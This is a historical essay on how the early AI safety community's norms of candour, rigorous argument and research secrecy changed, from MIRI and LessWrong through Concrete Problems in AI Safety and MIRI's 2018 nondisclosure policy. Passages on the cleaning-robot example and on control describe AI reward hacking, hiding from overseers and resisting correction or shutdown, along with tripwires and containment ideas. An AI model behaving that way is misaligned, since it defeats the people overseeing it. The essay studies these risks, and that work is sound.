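# How the early AI safety community's norms of candour, argument and secrecy weakened, and whether they should have

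## The three founding norms and the reasons for them, 2000–2014

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm. Before about 2015 only a few dozen people worked on it, most of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the web forum LessWrong or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. This early community had three norms. Its members said openly that human extinction was at stake, held each other to demanding standards of argument, and believed in withholding ideas that might speed up the building of powerful AI. The field has since grown large, with university groups and teams inside AI companies, and people who remember the early years disagree about how much of these norms is left and how much was worth keeping.

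MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school and taught himself. Many of his first readers came from mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope technology will radically improve the human condition, and others came from economics blogs. *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han's critical essay on the community's writing, traces that writing to the comment threads of Overcoming Bias, the group blog from which Yudkowsky split off LessWrong in 2009. Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think, the Sequences, became the forum's common reading. The cryptographer Wei Dai was a regular, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented there early on.

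The early AI safety community was tiny. The Singularity Institute had a budget of $541,080 in 2009 and lost $118,803 to theft that year, according to Holden Karnofsky (2012), who was then running the charity evaluator GiveWell with a partner. In October 2013 he asked who at MIRI was doing what, and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records the answer in a few lines. Yudkowsky was about to write up some open problems, perhaps on Facebook first. Three people ran the administration and the workshops, and the mathematician Paul Christiano was extending a result from a workshop the year before.

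### The norms and their reasons

Karnofsky summarised the Institute's central argument, and its executive director reviewed his draft. According to the argument, a computer vastly more intelligent than people may appear within 20 to 100 years. It will try to maximise some measure of success, and nobody will be able to stop it. People value only a tiny subset of the things such a machine could pursue, so unless its designers take great care, it will pursue something else and "essentially wipe out humanity (or worse)". This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. On this view, ordinary engineering would lead to extinction by default, so anyone who spoke only of accidents or misuse would have left out the reason for the work.

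Yudkowsky did not soften his views for colleagues. In the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that if the AI theorist Marcus Hutter designed a supposedly harmless AI, "it automatically kills him", and added that Hutter was unusually smart.

Such talk led many people to laugh the subject off, which Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell (2010), thought a shame. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, explained in *Information Hazards* (2011) how a subject that attracts cranks can suffer. Able researchers avoid it, or protect their reputations with heavy formalism and expensive equipment, which cranks find hard to copy, even where these are worse ways to study the question. He was writing about unfashionable topics in general, but AI safety researchers would face the same pressure as soon as they wanted academic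 standing.

The norm of argument arose because nobody could experiment on a machine that did not exist. The work therefore depended on the quality of its reasoning, and the Sequences dealt at length with how reasoning goes wrong. Good practice meant laying out premises one by one, stating confidence as a number so that others could hold the writer to it, announcing changes of mind, and criticising one's own side. Han, who is critical of what the genre became, credits the rationalists, as the forum's regulars called themselves, with a love of self-criticism. In the 2012 thread, one member of the Institute publicly asked whether its staff were rational in general or merely good at philosophy, and wondered if keeping a small business alive for five years might train judgement better than exercises against bias.

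The norm of withholding some research needs more explanation than the other two. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and the early community mostly called this "Friendly AI". In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early supporter, gave the example of "tripwires", concealed mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever they are used for. If capabilities advance faster than alignment, somebody builds a powerful system that nobody can control. The community therefore aimed to advance safety faster than capabilities, which it called differential progress. It follows that a researcher can do harm by publishing a true and interesting result. This reasoning depends on being able to tell the two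 kinds of research apart, and Richard Ngo, a researcher who entered the field later, has come to doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between them.

Bostrom supplied the general concept of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in an idea alone. For example, a competent physicist who hears that a fission bomb is possible, or sees that one has worked, can figure out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous fact that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to find it.

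The part of Bostrom's paper closest to the community's worry is about weapons. A country far ahead of its rivals gains little by inventing the fission bomb early, because secrets leak, the rivals catch up, and both sides reach a more destructive kind of war sooner. The leader does best to advance at the slowest pace that preserves its lead. Applied to an AI laboratory, the same reasoning is the case for withholding information. But Bostrom was cataloguing the harms information can do, and he expressly left open how they weigh against its benefits.

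In practice this norm was younger and looser than the other two. Yudkowsky had started out wanting to hasten superhuman AI, and the Institute was slow to follow when he changed his mind. Luke Muehlhauser, who joined in 2011 and soon became its executive director, mentioned in the 2012 thread that the Institute had once paid for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Yudkowsky also introduced Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, at an event Thiel co-hosted with the Institute. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for his book *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to Thiel. MIRI made nondisclosure its default only in 2018, so any decline in secrecy since the early years began from a fairly low level.

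### What would count as erosion

A norm erodes when people stop keeping it because it has become burdensome, but not when they stop because they have learned something. To tell the two apart, we can check whether people's belief in the reasons for the norm changed before their conduct did, and whether they said so at the time.

This is fairly easy to apply to candour. A researcher who still thinks extinction quite likely, and tells friends so, but speaks to officials and reviewers only of "reliability" is no longer following the norm. Researchers can lower their estimate and explain why, or give a talk on a narrower risk, without breaking the norm, as long as they do not dodge questions about the larger risk.

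It is harder to tell whether standards of argument have weakened, because one way of testing claims can replace another. Experiments and peer review may catch errors that essays miss, and where they do, replacing essays with them is an improvement. The signs of erosion are that writers stop stating premises an opponent could attack, stop recording their failed predictions, or criticise their own employers and funders less sharply than they criticise others.

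Researchers erode the norm of withholding when they expect a result to speed up AI but publish it anyway because a career or a product requires it. They have a good reason to publish if the result is already common knowledge, or if outsiders need it to check a safety claim. But somebody needs to have made that argument before the release, because almost any publication can look justified afterwards.

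Motives are hard to see, and a person whose salary depends on a conclusion may still be right about it. The danger is motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards what one would like to be true. A single change of mind is weak evidence of this, but a long run of changes that all favoured the person's financial interests would be stronger.

### Karnofsky's critique

This account matters little if the early community never followed its own norms. The best evidence from the time of whether it did is Karnofsky's critique, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012 to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He took risk from AI seriously and had debated the Institute's supporters for years.

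Karnofsky first objected to the plan itself. He put the probability of disaster above 90 percent even if the Institute produced a formal argument that its AI was Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people checked it. He quoted Wei Dai on cryptography, where, even after decades of practice, designers still prove a scheme secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or proved the wrong thing. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

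He then distinguished tools from agents. Both kinds of program work out which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool reports that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it calculates which route scores best and displays it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose to build a tool, that doing so was far safer, and that the Institute had simply assumed an AGI would be an agent. He also thought that the Institute's scenario needed a sudden jump to general intelligence, and that nobody had publicly argued for one. He was more than 90 percent confident that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He concluded that if the Institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all,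 it would increase it.

The rest of the post concerns the norm of argument. Karnofsky wrote that the Institute's people believed they were more rational than others, and that he saw no good evidence for it. When outsiders rejected their case, he wrote, they tended to assume the outsiders reasoned badly, rather than work on improving their own arguments.

The replies were unusually candid for an organisation under attack. Muehlhauser said that each complaint was either correct or one that the Institute had not clearly rebutted in writing. He put the point about tools in the second group. He said that his colleagues had "tested every method except the method of trying" when it came to management. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. One delighted reader asked whether staff were allowed to say such things on the public internet.

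So the community could take criticism, and it gave ground in public. It did worse on explicit premises. The assumption that an AGI would be an agent carried much of the case for extinction, and by the director's own admission nobody had defended it clearly. (The assumption itself has held up better than the objection. A system administrator in the thread remarked that he routinely turned programs that answered questions into programs that acted, once they worked reliably, to save himself trouble. AI companies have since done much the same.)

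Followers did not always share their leaders' standards either. Prominent figures at MIRI rejected the argument that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was minute. Yet Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had relied mainly on that argument.

Ngo criticises Karnofsky's own method, pointing out that Karnofsky later called the lack of impressive endorsements the most important data point about MIRI. Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007 and began to fund work on it in 2015, after prestigious people had taken it up. Ngo thinks he lost eight years by attending to reputation. That is a fair complaint about how Karnofsky weighed the evidence on AI risk, but it doesn't answer his objection about untested proofs.

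### The deletion of Roko's post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user with the pseudonym Roko posted an argument based on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory in which an agent considers how its choice correlates with the choices of others who can model its reasoning. Two such agents, if each knows enough about the other, can cooperate without ever meeting, even across time. Roko argued that the same reasoning made blackmail possible. He suggested that a benevolent future superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risk and did not give everything they could to reduce it. Anyone able to foresee this would already feel the threat. Because the threat would be most effective against people who had thought the argument through, reading it was supposed to be dangerous. The argument was therefore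 nicknamed Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile whose glance kills.

Most readers rejected the argument, reasoning that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject for several years. According to the community's own reference entry, *Roko's basilisk*, this had the opposite of the effect he wanted. The website RationalWiki spread the story that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the ban kept them from answering on their own forum, which *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* treats as a main source of the myth. By 2014 the idea had reached the magazine *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd*. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, one angry user, waitingforgodel, threatened to retaliate against deletions by promoting a law that he thought would make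 the first AI less likely to be safe.

A defender of the deletion argued that if a post raised the chance of an AI going wrong by a trillionth of a percent, it was almost certainly not worth having. Another user called this silly, because nobody could assign such a probability. Like the plea for donations that the Institute's leaders disowned, the defence relied on multiplying a minute probability by an enormous stake, and it would justify deleting nearly anything.

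In a paper the following year, Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people who notice the concealment infer that the secret is valuable. Yudkowsky came to regard his outburst as foolish, but he kept the rule behind it. In 2014 he wrote that people with expert knowledge of such a hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular version fails.

The episode counts less against secrecy about AI research than its fame suggests. Roko's idea would not have helped anybody build anything. Yudkowsky also removed another person's post from a public forum and objected to it in capital letters, whereas outsiders are far less likely to notice a researcher not publishing their own result. The episode is good evidence against conspicuous censorship and against leaving a rumour unanswered for years. LessWrong's users were still arguing about it in 2026. A former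 research associate of the Institute said the post was ordinary for its time and memorable only because of the overreaction. Another user answered that inventing a dangerous idea and then publishing it is stupid if you believe in the danger and obnoxious if you don't.

### Was the early community clear-headed?

That argument began under *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective series by Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and now works on agent foundations, the attempt to find a mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoners. He describes the community's plan as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities" and asks why alignment researchers at the companies advanced capabilities so much. He calls the early rationalists a beacon of intellectual clarity.

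Ngo uses "clarity" to mean the ability to take a simple idea, absorb it and build the next idea on it. His examples include Steve Omohundro's paper on the subgoals that AIs with very different final goals would share. Ngo says the paper contains no surprising result, but that no other community could reliably produce such analyses or build on them. He also credits the community with the idea that a trained system might acquire goals separate from the objective its trainers set. Ngo admits that he has a stake in agent foundations, the tradition he is praising, and concedes that rationalists often treated informal arguments about AI as more decisive than they were.

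Wei Dai, the cryptographer whom Karnofsky had quoted fourteen years before, replied in the comments that this supposed clarity had included a plan for a small team, possibly with only one philosopher, to build a Friendly AI that would recursively improve itself. Dai considered this a huge strategic error. He had criticised the plan when most of LessWrong supported it, and he took it as a sign that people in general, including those at MIRI, are bad at strategy and philosophy. He added that if Karnofsky's foundation had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that attempt.

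Ngo thought Dai was probably overstating how far the plan described MIRI's real strategy. He also replied that the plan would fail gracefully. Its first step was to solve agent foundations, and a team that got stuck there would have produced some mathematics and harmed nobody, whereas spending heavily on computing power to build systems that nobody understands could do harm. A team that succeeded would understand agency far better and could then reconsider its strategy.

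In 2013 MIRI's staff were working on open problems and probability theory, which fits Ngo's description. But the reply covers only a failure at the plan's first step. Karnofsky objected to the last step, in which a team that believes its proof switches the machine on. A failure there would not have been graceful. A reader can accept both that the plan did little harm because it stalled early and that a clear-headed community should have been more alarmed by how it was meant to end.

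When MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI itself matters to the dispute over money, and the evidence is stronger for 2012 than for 2016. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that the Institute was seeking to do so. When Ngo asked for a source for 2016, Dai cited the plan MIRI had stated around 2013 and the absence of any clear retraction that he could find until much later. He also recalled Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, telling him some time after 2016 that it was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He accepted that by 2016 MIRI was moving away from an AI that would act on humanity's values as a whole, towards a more limited one that would carry out a single decisive task. Another commenter doubted the whole account, citing an interview in which Yudkowsky says that he did his crying in 2015, apparently because he already thought the situation hopeless. The lack of a retraction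 and a second-hand conversation are weak evidence of what MIRI intended in 2016, so the question remains open for that year.

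## How safety research was presented to mainstream machine learning, 2015–2022

In mid-2014, fewer than five people worked full time on aligning AI, according to *An Astounding Year* (2015), a progress report by MIRI's new director, Nate Soares. The people most likely to build a powerful system were in universities and companies, working on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Anyone who wanted to influence what they built had to win them over. From 2015, safety researchers increasingly wrote for this audience, and they wrote less about extinction.

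### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The first large attempt to win over mainstream machine learning researchers was a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Institute was a new nonprofit whose co-founders included Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, quotes the Institute's purpose as "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". About 80 people came, including the founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk and several people from MIRI. The organisers kept the press out, and nobody could share another participant's talk without permission.

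In private they did discuss the original argument. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists three hours on "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth that might follow once machines can improve their own design. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk were among the speakers, and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg sat on the panel. The organisers wanted to know whether anyone could contain a self-improving machine and whether "friendly AI" was feasible. Other sessions dealt with jobs, the law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Soares arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but found that people quickly agreed there were many challenges ahead.

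The open letter that came out of the meeting is far milder. Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. It covers AI's recent successes and growing influence on society, mentions an end to disease and poverty, and recommends research on how to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and its closest reference to the problem of control is the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

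Two of the organisers had been much blunter in May 2014. Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, wrote *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent, with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. It has nearly the same sentence about huge potential benefits as the letter, but follows it with a warning that the letter lacks: success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". The four compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they'll leave the lights on.

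Tegmark and Russell had published their fears under their own names eight months before, so it would be unfair to call this concealment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the first seventy or so signatories, according to the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, and eventually so did more than 8,000 others. But the signatures are poor evidence of what the signers believed, because they had agreed only that AI should be robust and beneficial, which hardly anybody disputes. Soares wrote of a consensus and expected that some people would look back on the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment. Brustein's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (2023) described the tone of the conference's documents as "predominantly upbeat".

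The Institute also wrote a long guide for grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It begins with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The early community's questions come later, under long-term priorities: how to confine a dangerous program, how to detect an intent to deceive, and how to build a system that lets people correct it. The survey also has a separate section on Tallinn's tripwires.

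Musk then gave $10 million, and by July the Future of Life Institute had received nearly 300 applications and chosen 37 teams to share $7 million. The $7 million was about thirteen times what the Singularity Institute had to spend in 2009. Musk probably did not donate because of the mild wording, since he was already recommending *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger, and had spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion. The wording probably mattered more for the applicants, because a computer scientist could ask for money to make AI "robust and beneficial" without having to tell colleagues that AI might kill people.

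### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) presented safety as a set of problems that machine-learning researchers could start on with the methods they already had. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one of them, Paul Christiano, had earlier worked on theory with MIRI. The paper dealt with accidents, defined as cases where a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example.

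Sometimes the designer specifies the wrong objective, which can go wrong in two ways:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision, or hides from the people who might point out new messes.

The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer can recognise good work but checking it often is impractical. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the whole office about every object. The remaining two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means letting the robot experiment with mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those in training, such as when a robot trained in an office has to clean a factory.

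A designer can subtract points if the robot breaks the vase, but the room contains too many other things to list. One alternative is to penalise change itself, so that the robot loses more points the further the room gets from its initial state. The robot will then resist every change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can be harmful too, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

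Another idea is to penalise "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent's possible actions control its future state. This also fails. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent either presses it or doesn't. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

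The vase example follows the older argument, in which an agent maximises one thing, is indifferent to everything else, and destroys something valuable for a tiny advantage. With humanity in place of the vase, this is the Singularity Institute's case as Karnofsky had summarised it. Amodei and colleagues chose not to put it that way. They wrote that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, that people could discuss accidents productively without them, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They also expected the same basic problems to matter more as AI advanced.

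This is easy to defend as a research strategy. If the small problem and the large one have the same structure, work on the small one helps with both, and people can run experiments on it. Those experiments provided a source of feedback, which Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that MIRI's plan lacked.

The two problems differ, however, in whether people can correct the system after it fails. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase, its owner can replace the vase and adjust the robot's reward, whereas the early community feared a system that would stop anyone from adjusting its reward. Amodei and colleagues give a parenthesis in their discussion of side effects to whether an agent would let people shut it down, which they call "an interesting problem in its own right".

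Their views were also harder to discern than Tegmark's and Russell's. In *What just happened?* Ngo notes that Dario Amodei, the lead author, was new to the field and wrote little publicly about his views, apart from a discussion with Yudkowsky in 2014. Readers therefore had few places to find out how likely he thought extinction was.

The paper became a standard reference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to explain what can go wrong.

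### What an academic career rewards

Ordinary career pressures were enough to discourage researchers from writing about extinction, without anyone forbidding it. Bostrom had described a similar effect in 2011 for subjects that attract cranks. For example, a doctoral student in 2017 who accepted the early community's argument and needed a topic could ask whether a machine far more intelligent than its makers would let them correct it. The student could also choose anomaly detection, which means getting a program to notice when an input is unlike anything in its training data.

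A conference reviewer has limited time to decide whether a paper shows something new. A student working on anomaly detection can report a score on a public dataset next to everybody else's scores. The question about correction has no dataset, so the reviewer would have to judge an argument about a machine that doesn't exist, and rejecting the paper is the safer choice.

Hiring committees, which may include nobody who works on safety, look at accepted papers and citations. Benchmarks earn many citations because everyone who uses one cites it. Grant panels ask what an applicant will produce in two or three years, and they trust people who have already produced something similar. After a few rounds of hiring and funding, the researchers who chose measurable questions have become the reviewers and supervisors, and new students learn from them what a safety problem looks like.

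Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give similar advice from inside the field in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They write that a problem is more likely to be tractable if it has measurable benchmarks on which researchers are making progress. It is more likely to be neglected if it concerns the far future or rare catastrophes, lies outside most researchers' skills, or "is not thought respectable or serious". The neglected questions are therefore often the hardest to turn into a paper. This is the judgement of two experienced researchers and doesn't show how many people changed topic for the sake of their careers.

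These pressures affect the writing as well as the choice of subject. A paragraph on extinction adds little to a paper on anomaly detection and might put off a reviewer. A student who wants to prevent extinction will therefore write much the same introduction as one who wants reliable cars.

In return, safety gained a place in ordinary computer science. By July 2015 the leading scientific society in AI had held its first workshop on safety and ethics, and two major conferences were planning their first sessions or workshops on AI safety. Russell and another prominent academic, Bart Selman, became advisers to MIRI. Measurable problems also let researchers see when a method fails, which the early community ought to have valued, given its taste for recorded predictions.

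But people could now join the field without accepting the original argument, or even hearing it. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes a colleague as saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Someone like that may do excellent work, but if they don't believe AI could cause extinction, they have no particular reason to notice when their work stops bearing on that risk, or to follow the norm of withholding results that would speed up AI.

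### "AI safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues treated privacy, security and fairness as worthy subjects separate from their own. But their definition of an accident sets no minimum for how bad the harm must be, and a bank's program that unexpectedly turns down good borrowers because of their race would fit it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems in their paper to real uses of AI.

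The terminology had already begun to change. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes its author's 2021 doctoral thesis, which says that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk, but that "AI alignment" had become more popular and was more specific. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) reported that "safety" had come to cover extinction, biased algorithms and the ethnic variety of the people in AI-generated pictures. The new American AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

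Yudkowsky told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. He said most people who worked on bias had scorned extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to end that work. He gave no evidence of this motive beyond their scorn.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti nearly the opposite. She said that academics and corporate trust and safety teams had defined safety broadly from the start, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow the definition. Her account is hard to reconcile with *Concrete Problems*, which put fairness in a separate category.

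The early community's claim to the word "safety" isn't strong either. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. It counts both existential risk and systemic injustice as additions to that meaning, so both sides of the quarrel had stretched a word that engineers were already using.

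Some philosophers prefer the broad meaning on its merits. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the best concept of AI safety would treat research on bias, misinformation and privacy as continuous with the field's traditional topics. This view is partly right, because a badly chosen objective can produce an unfair loan decision as well as a catastrophe. But a shared cause doesn't make two problems equally urgent. If one name covers both, an organisation can report a lot of work on AI safety without having done anything to reduce the risk of extinction.

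Some people in the early community's circle responded with a deliberately clumsy name, "AI notkilleveryoneism". A 2023 post on MIRI's blog uses it with "alignment" in brackets, as if to translate. The name describes the aim too plainly for anyone to stretch it to cover fairness in lending, but it would also be hard to use in a grant application.

### Putting extinction back into papers

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika tried a more respectable approach in June 2022. They observed that existential risk motivated much safety research, but that the literature had no grounded discussion of it. Their *X-Risk Analysis* supplied one in the language of engineers who work on chemical plants and aircraft.

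Hendrycks and Mazeika start from a rough formula in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. To reduce the risk from a leak, the owner of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals, build far from towns or give workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide this risk by the ability to cope afterwards. If people lose control of a strong AI system, they may have no ability to cope, in which case the risk grows without limit. This brings back the possibility of a failure from which nobody recovers, which the cleaning robot example had left out.

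They make the same point with "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Most products eventually become reliable enough, but an existential catastrophe can't be allowed to happen even once. Each further nine makes permanent failure ten times less likely. On the simple assumption that such catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, it also lets civilisation last ten times as long on average.

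Hendrycks and Mazeika's most useful proposal concerns capabilities externalities, the gains in general ability that safety work produces as a side effect. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher can raise a safety score just by building a better classifier and present the result as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both safety and general ability, for example anomaly detection alongside accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and to show that safety improved more than the gain in accuracy would explain. They are wary of training language models on people's preferences, the approach later used in ChatGPT, because users prefer smarter models. The early community had talked about differential progress for years, and this proposal gave reviewers a way to check for it.

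An appendix contains "X-Risk Sheets", a tool with which researchers can analyse how their own safety papers bear on existential risk.

*X-Risk Analysis* brought back the subject of existential risk but conveyed less of the alarm. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe existential risk from AI as "often thought low probability" and cite single-digit percentage estimates for the next century. That same month Yudkowsky posted *AGI ruin* (2022) on LessWrong, arguing that training alone could not align a powerful AGI and that the field was making no meaningful progress. A machine-learning researcher who read only *X-Risk Analysis* would have learned that extinction was a legitimate topic, but not how frightened some of the people who raised it were.

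Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the demand that a safety paper show a direct link to some disaster it would prevent. They argue that accidents in complex systems have many diffuse causes, such as competitive pressure and a poor safety culture. That may well be true, but it lets researchers claim that almost any paper helps. Ngo objects to this kind of reasoning because the future could go in so many ways that researchers can always find a scenario in which the work they already want to do matters.

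Measuring safety and capabilities side by side guards against such excuses, but it requires a score for each. Researchers had scores for anomaly detection and the other problems that academic careers already favoured, but not for whether a machine more intelligent than its makers would let them correct it.

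## MIRI's closed research and the argument over publishing, 2018–2021

MIRI stopped publishing most of its work while much of the field was learning to write for peer review. Nate Soares, its executive director, announced the change in a strategy update in November 2018. Under the new policy, which he called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually based on "a specific anticipated safety upside" (Soares, 2018). In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios described MIRI as the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and as the most extreme case it had seen of researchers worrying about openness.

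The success of the Puerto Rico conference had helped make closed research possible. Soares explained that the drawbacks had kept MIRI from closing its research years earlier. Since the conference, however, many other people had been trying to interest machine-learning researchers in safety, and MIRI no longer thought outreach was what it did best. It also had more money. It could therefore risk annoying some outsiders and get on with the research.

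### What MIRI was working on

MIRI called its research "deconfusion", which Soares explained as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Once somebody has become less confused, they can pass their understanding on. Soares gave the example of how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, which he couldn't understand at ten but could by twenty. He was a worse mathematician than Georg Cantor or the best mathematicians of 1700, but he had learned coherent concepts that other people had since worked out.

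Soares thought that AI researchers were still at the ten-year-old's stage in their understanding of words such as "optimization" and "aiming", but that they might build AGI anyway. Evolution produced humans without understanding anything. It selected them for passing on their genes, yet people use birth control. Similarly, a company that trained an AI to pursue one goal might end up with a system that pursued another. MIRI hoped that clearer concepts would let developers understand the problem properly before they built such a system.

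In 2017 MIRI had started looking for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted methods whose workings people could understand from the start. Its engineers wrote much of the software in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. Soares said none of it would be doing tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon.

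MIRI was already cautious about publishing. In 2016 it released logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result was safe to publish, even though it involved no practical engineering.

### The reasons for secrecy

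Soares gave five reasons for the new policy:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
- Outsiders would gain little from half-confused ideas. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could safely wait for Maxwell.
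- Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they didn't have to write explanations or defend their intuitions to a wide audience.
- Work on alignment might lead to advances in capabilities, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine an idea before publishing it than before mentioning it to a colleague.

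Most of these reasons concern productivity. Only the last two involve the danger of helping capabilities researchers, and there Soares was also concerned with how worrying about it affected MIRI's own staff. So the policy could have been worthwhile even if MIRI never had a dangerous idea, provided that secrecy made the research faster. Soares expected the policy to bring "a significant net speed-up".

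Soares's evidence was what researchers told him. Several, himself included, had noticed that they flinched away from an idea if they hadn't yet considered where it might lead. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everybody knew nothing would get out without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers said they thought more freely there and their brainstorming went further.

This is plausible, but the cause is unclear. A retreat is also a break from routine, with a small group of friends and few interruptions. Two years later, MIRI wrote that retreats presumably owe much of their energy to being novel and short, though it suspected there was more to it. Nobody seems to have compared a closed retreat with an open one. We also can't judge whether the ideas were any good from how free people felt.

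Soares said he was reporting what he believed, not necessarily why, and wasn't offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position. This was candid, but it gave critics less to argue against than the early community's standards would have required.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

To explain the danger, Soares compared ordinary computer arithmetic with interval arithmetic. Ordinary arithmetic makes small rounding errors, so a program that calculates the square root of 2 returns a number that is very slightly wrong, and the user doesn't know by how much. In interval arithmetic, the program takes and returns lower and upper bounds, so it might report that the answer lies between 1.414 and 1.415. This takes some careful thought to get right and doesn't make the calculation any faster. The only reason to use it is to be sure that the error isn't larger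 than you assumed.

Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights would help AI developers make their systems safer without helping anyone reach AGI sooner, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible.

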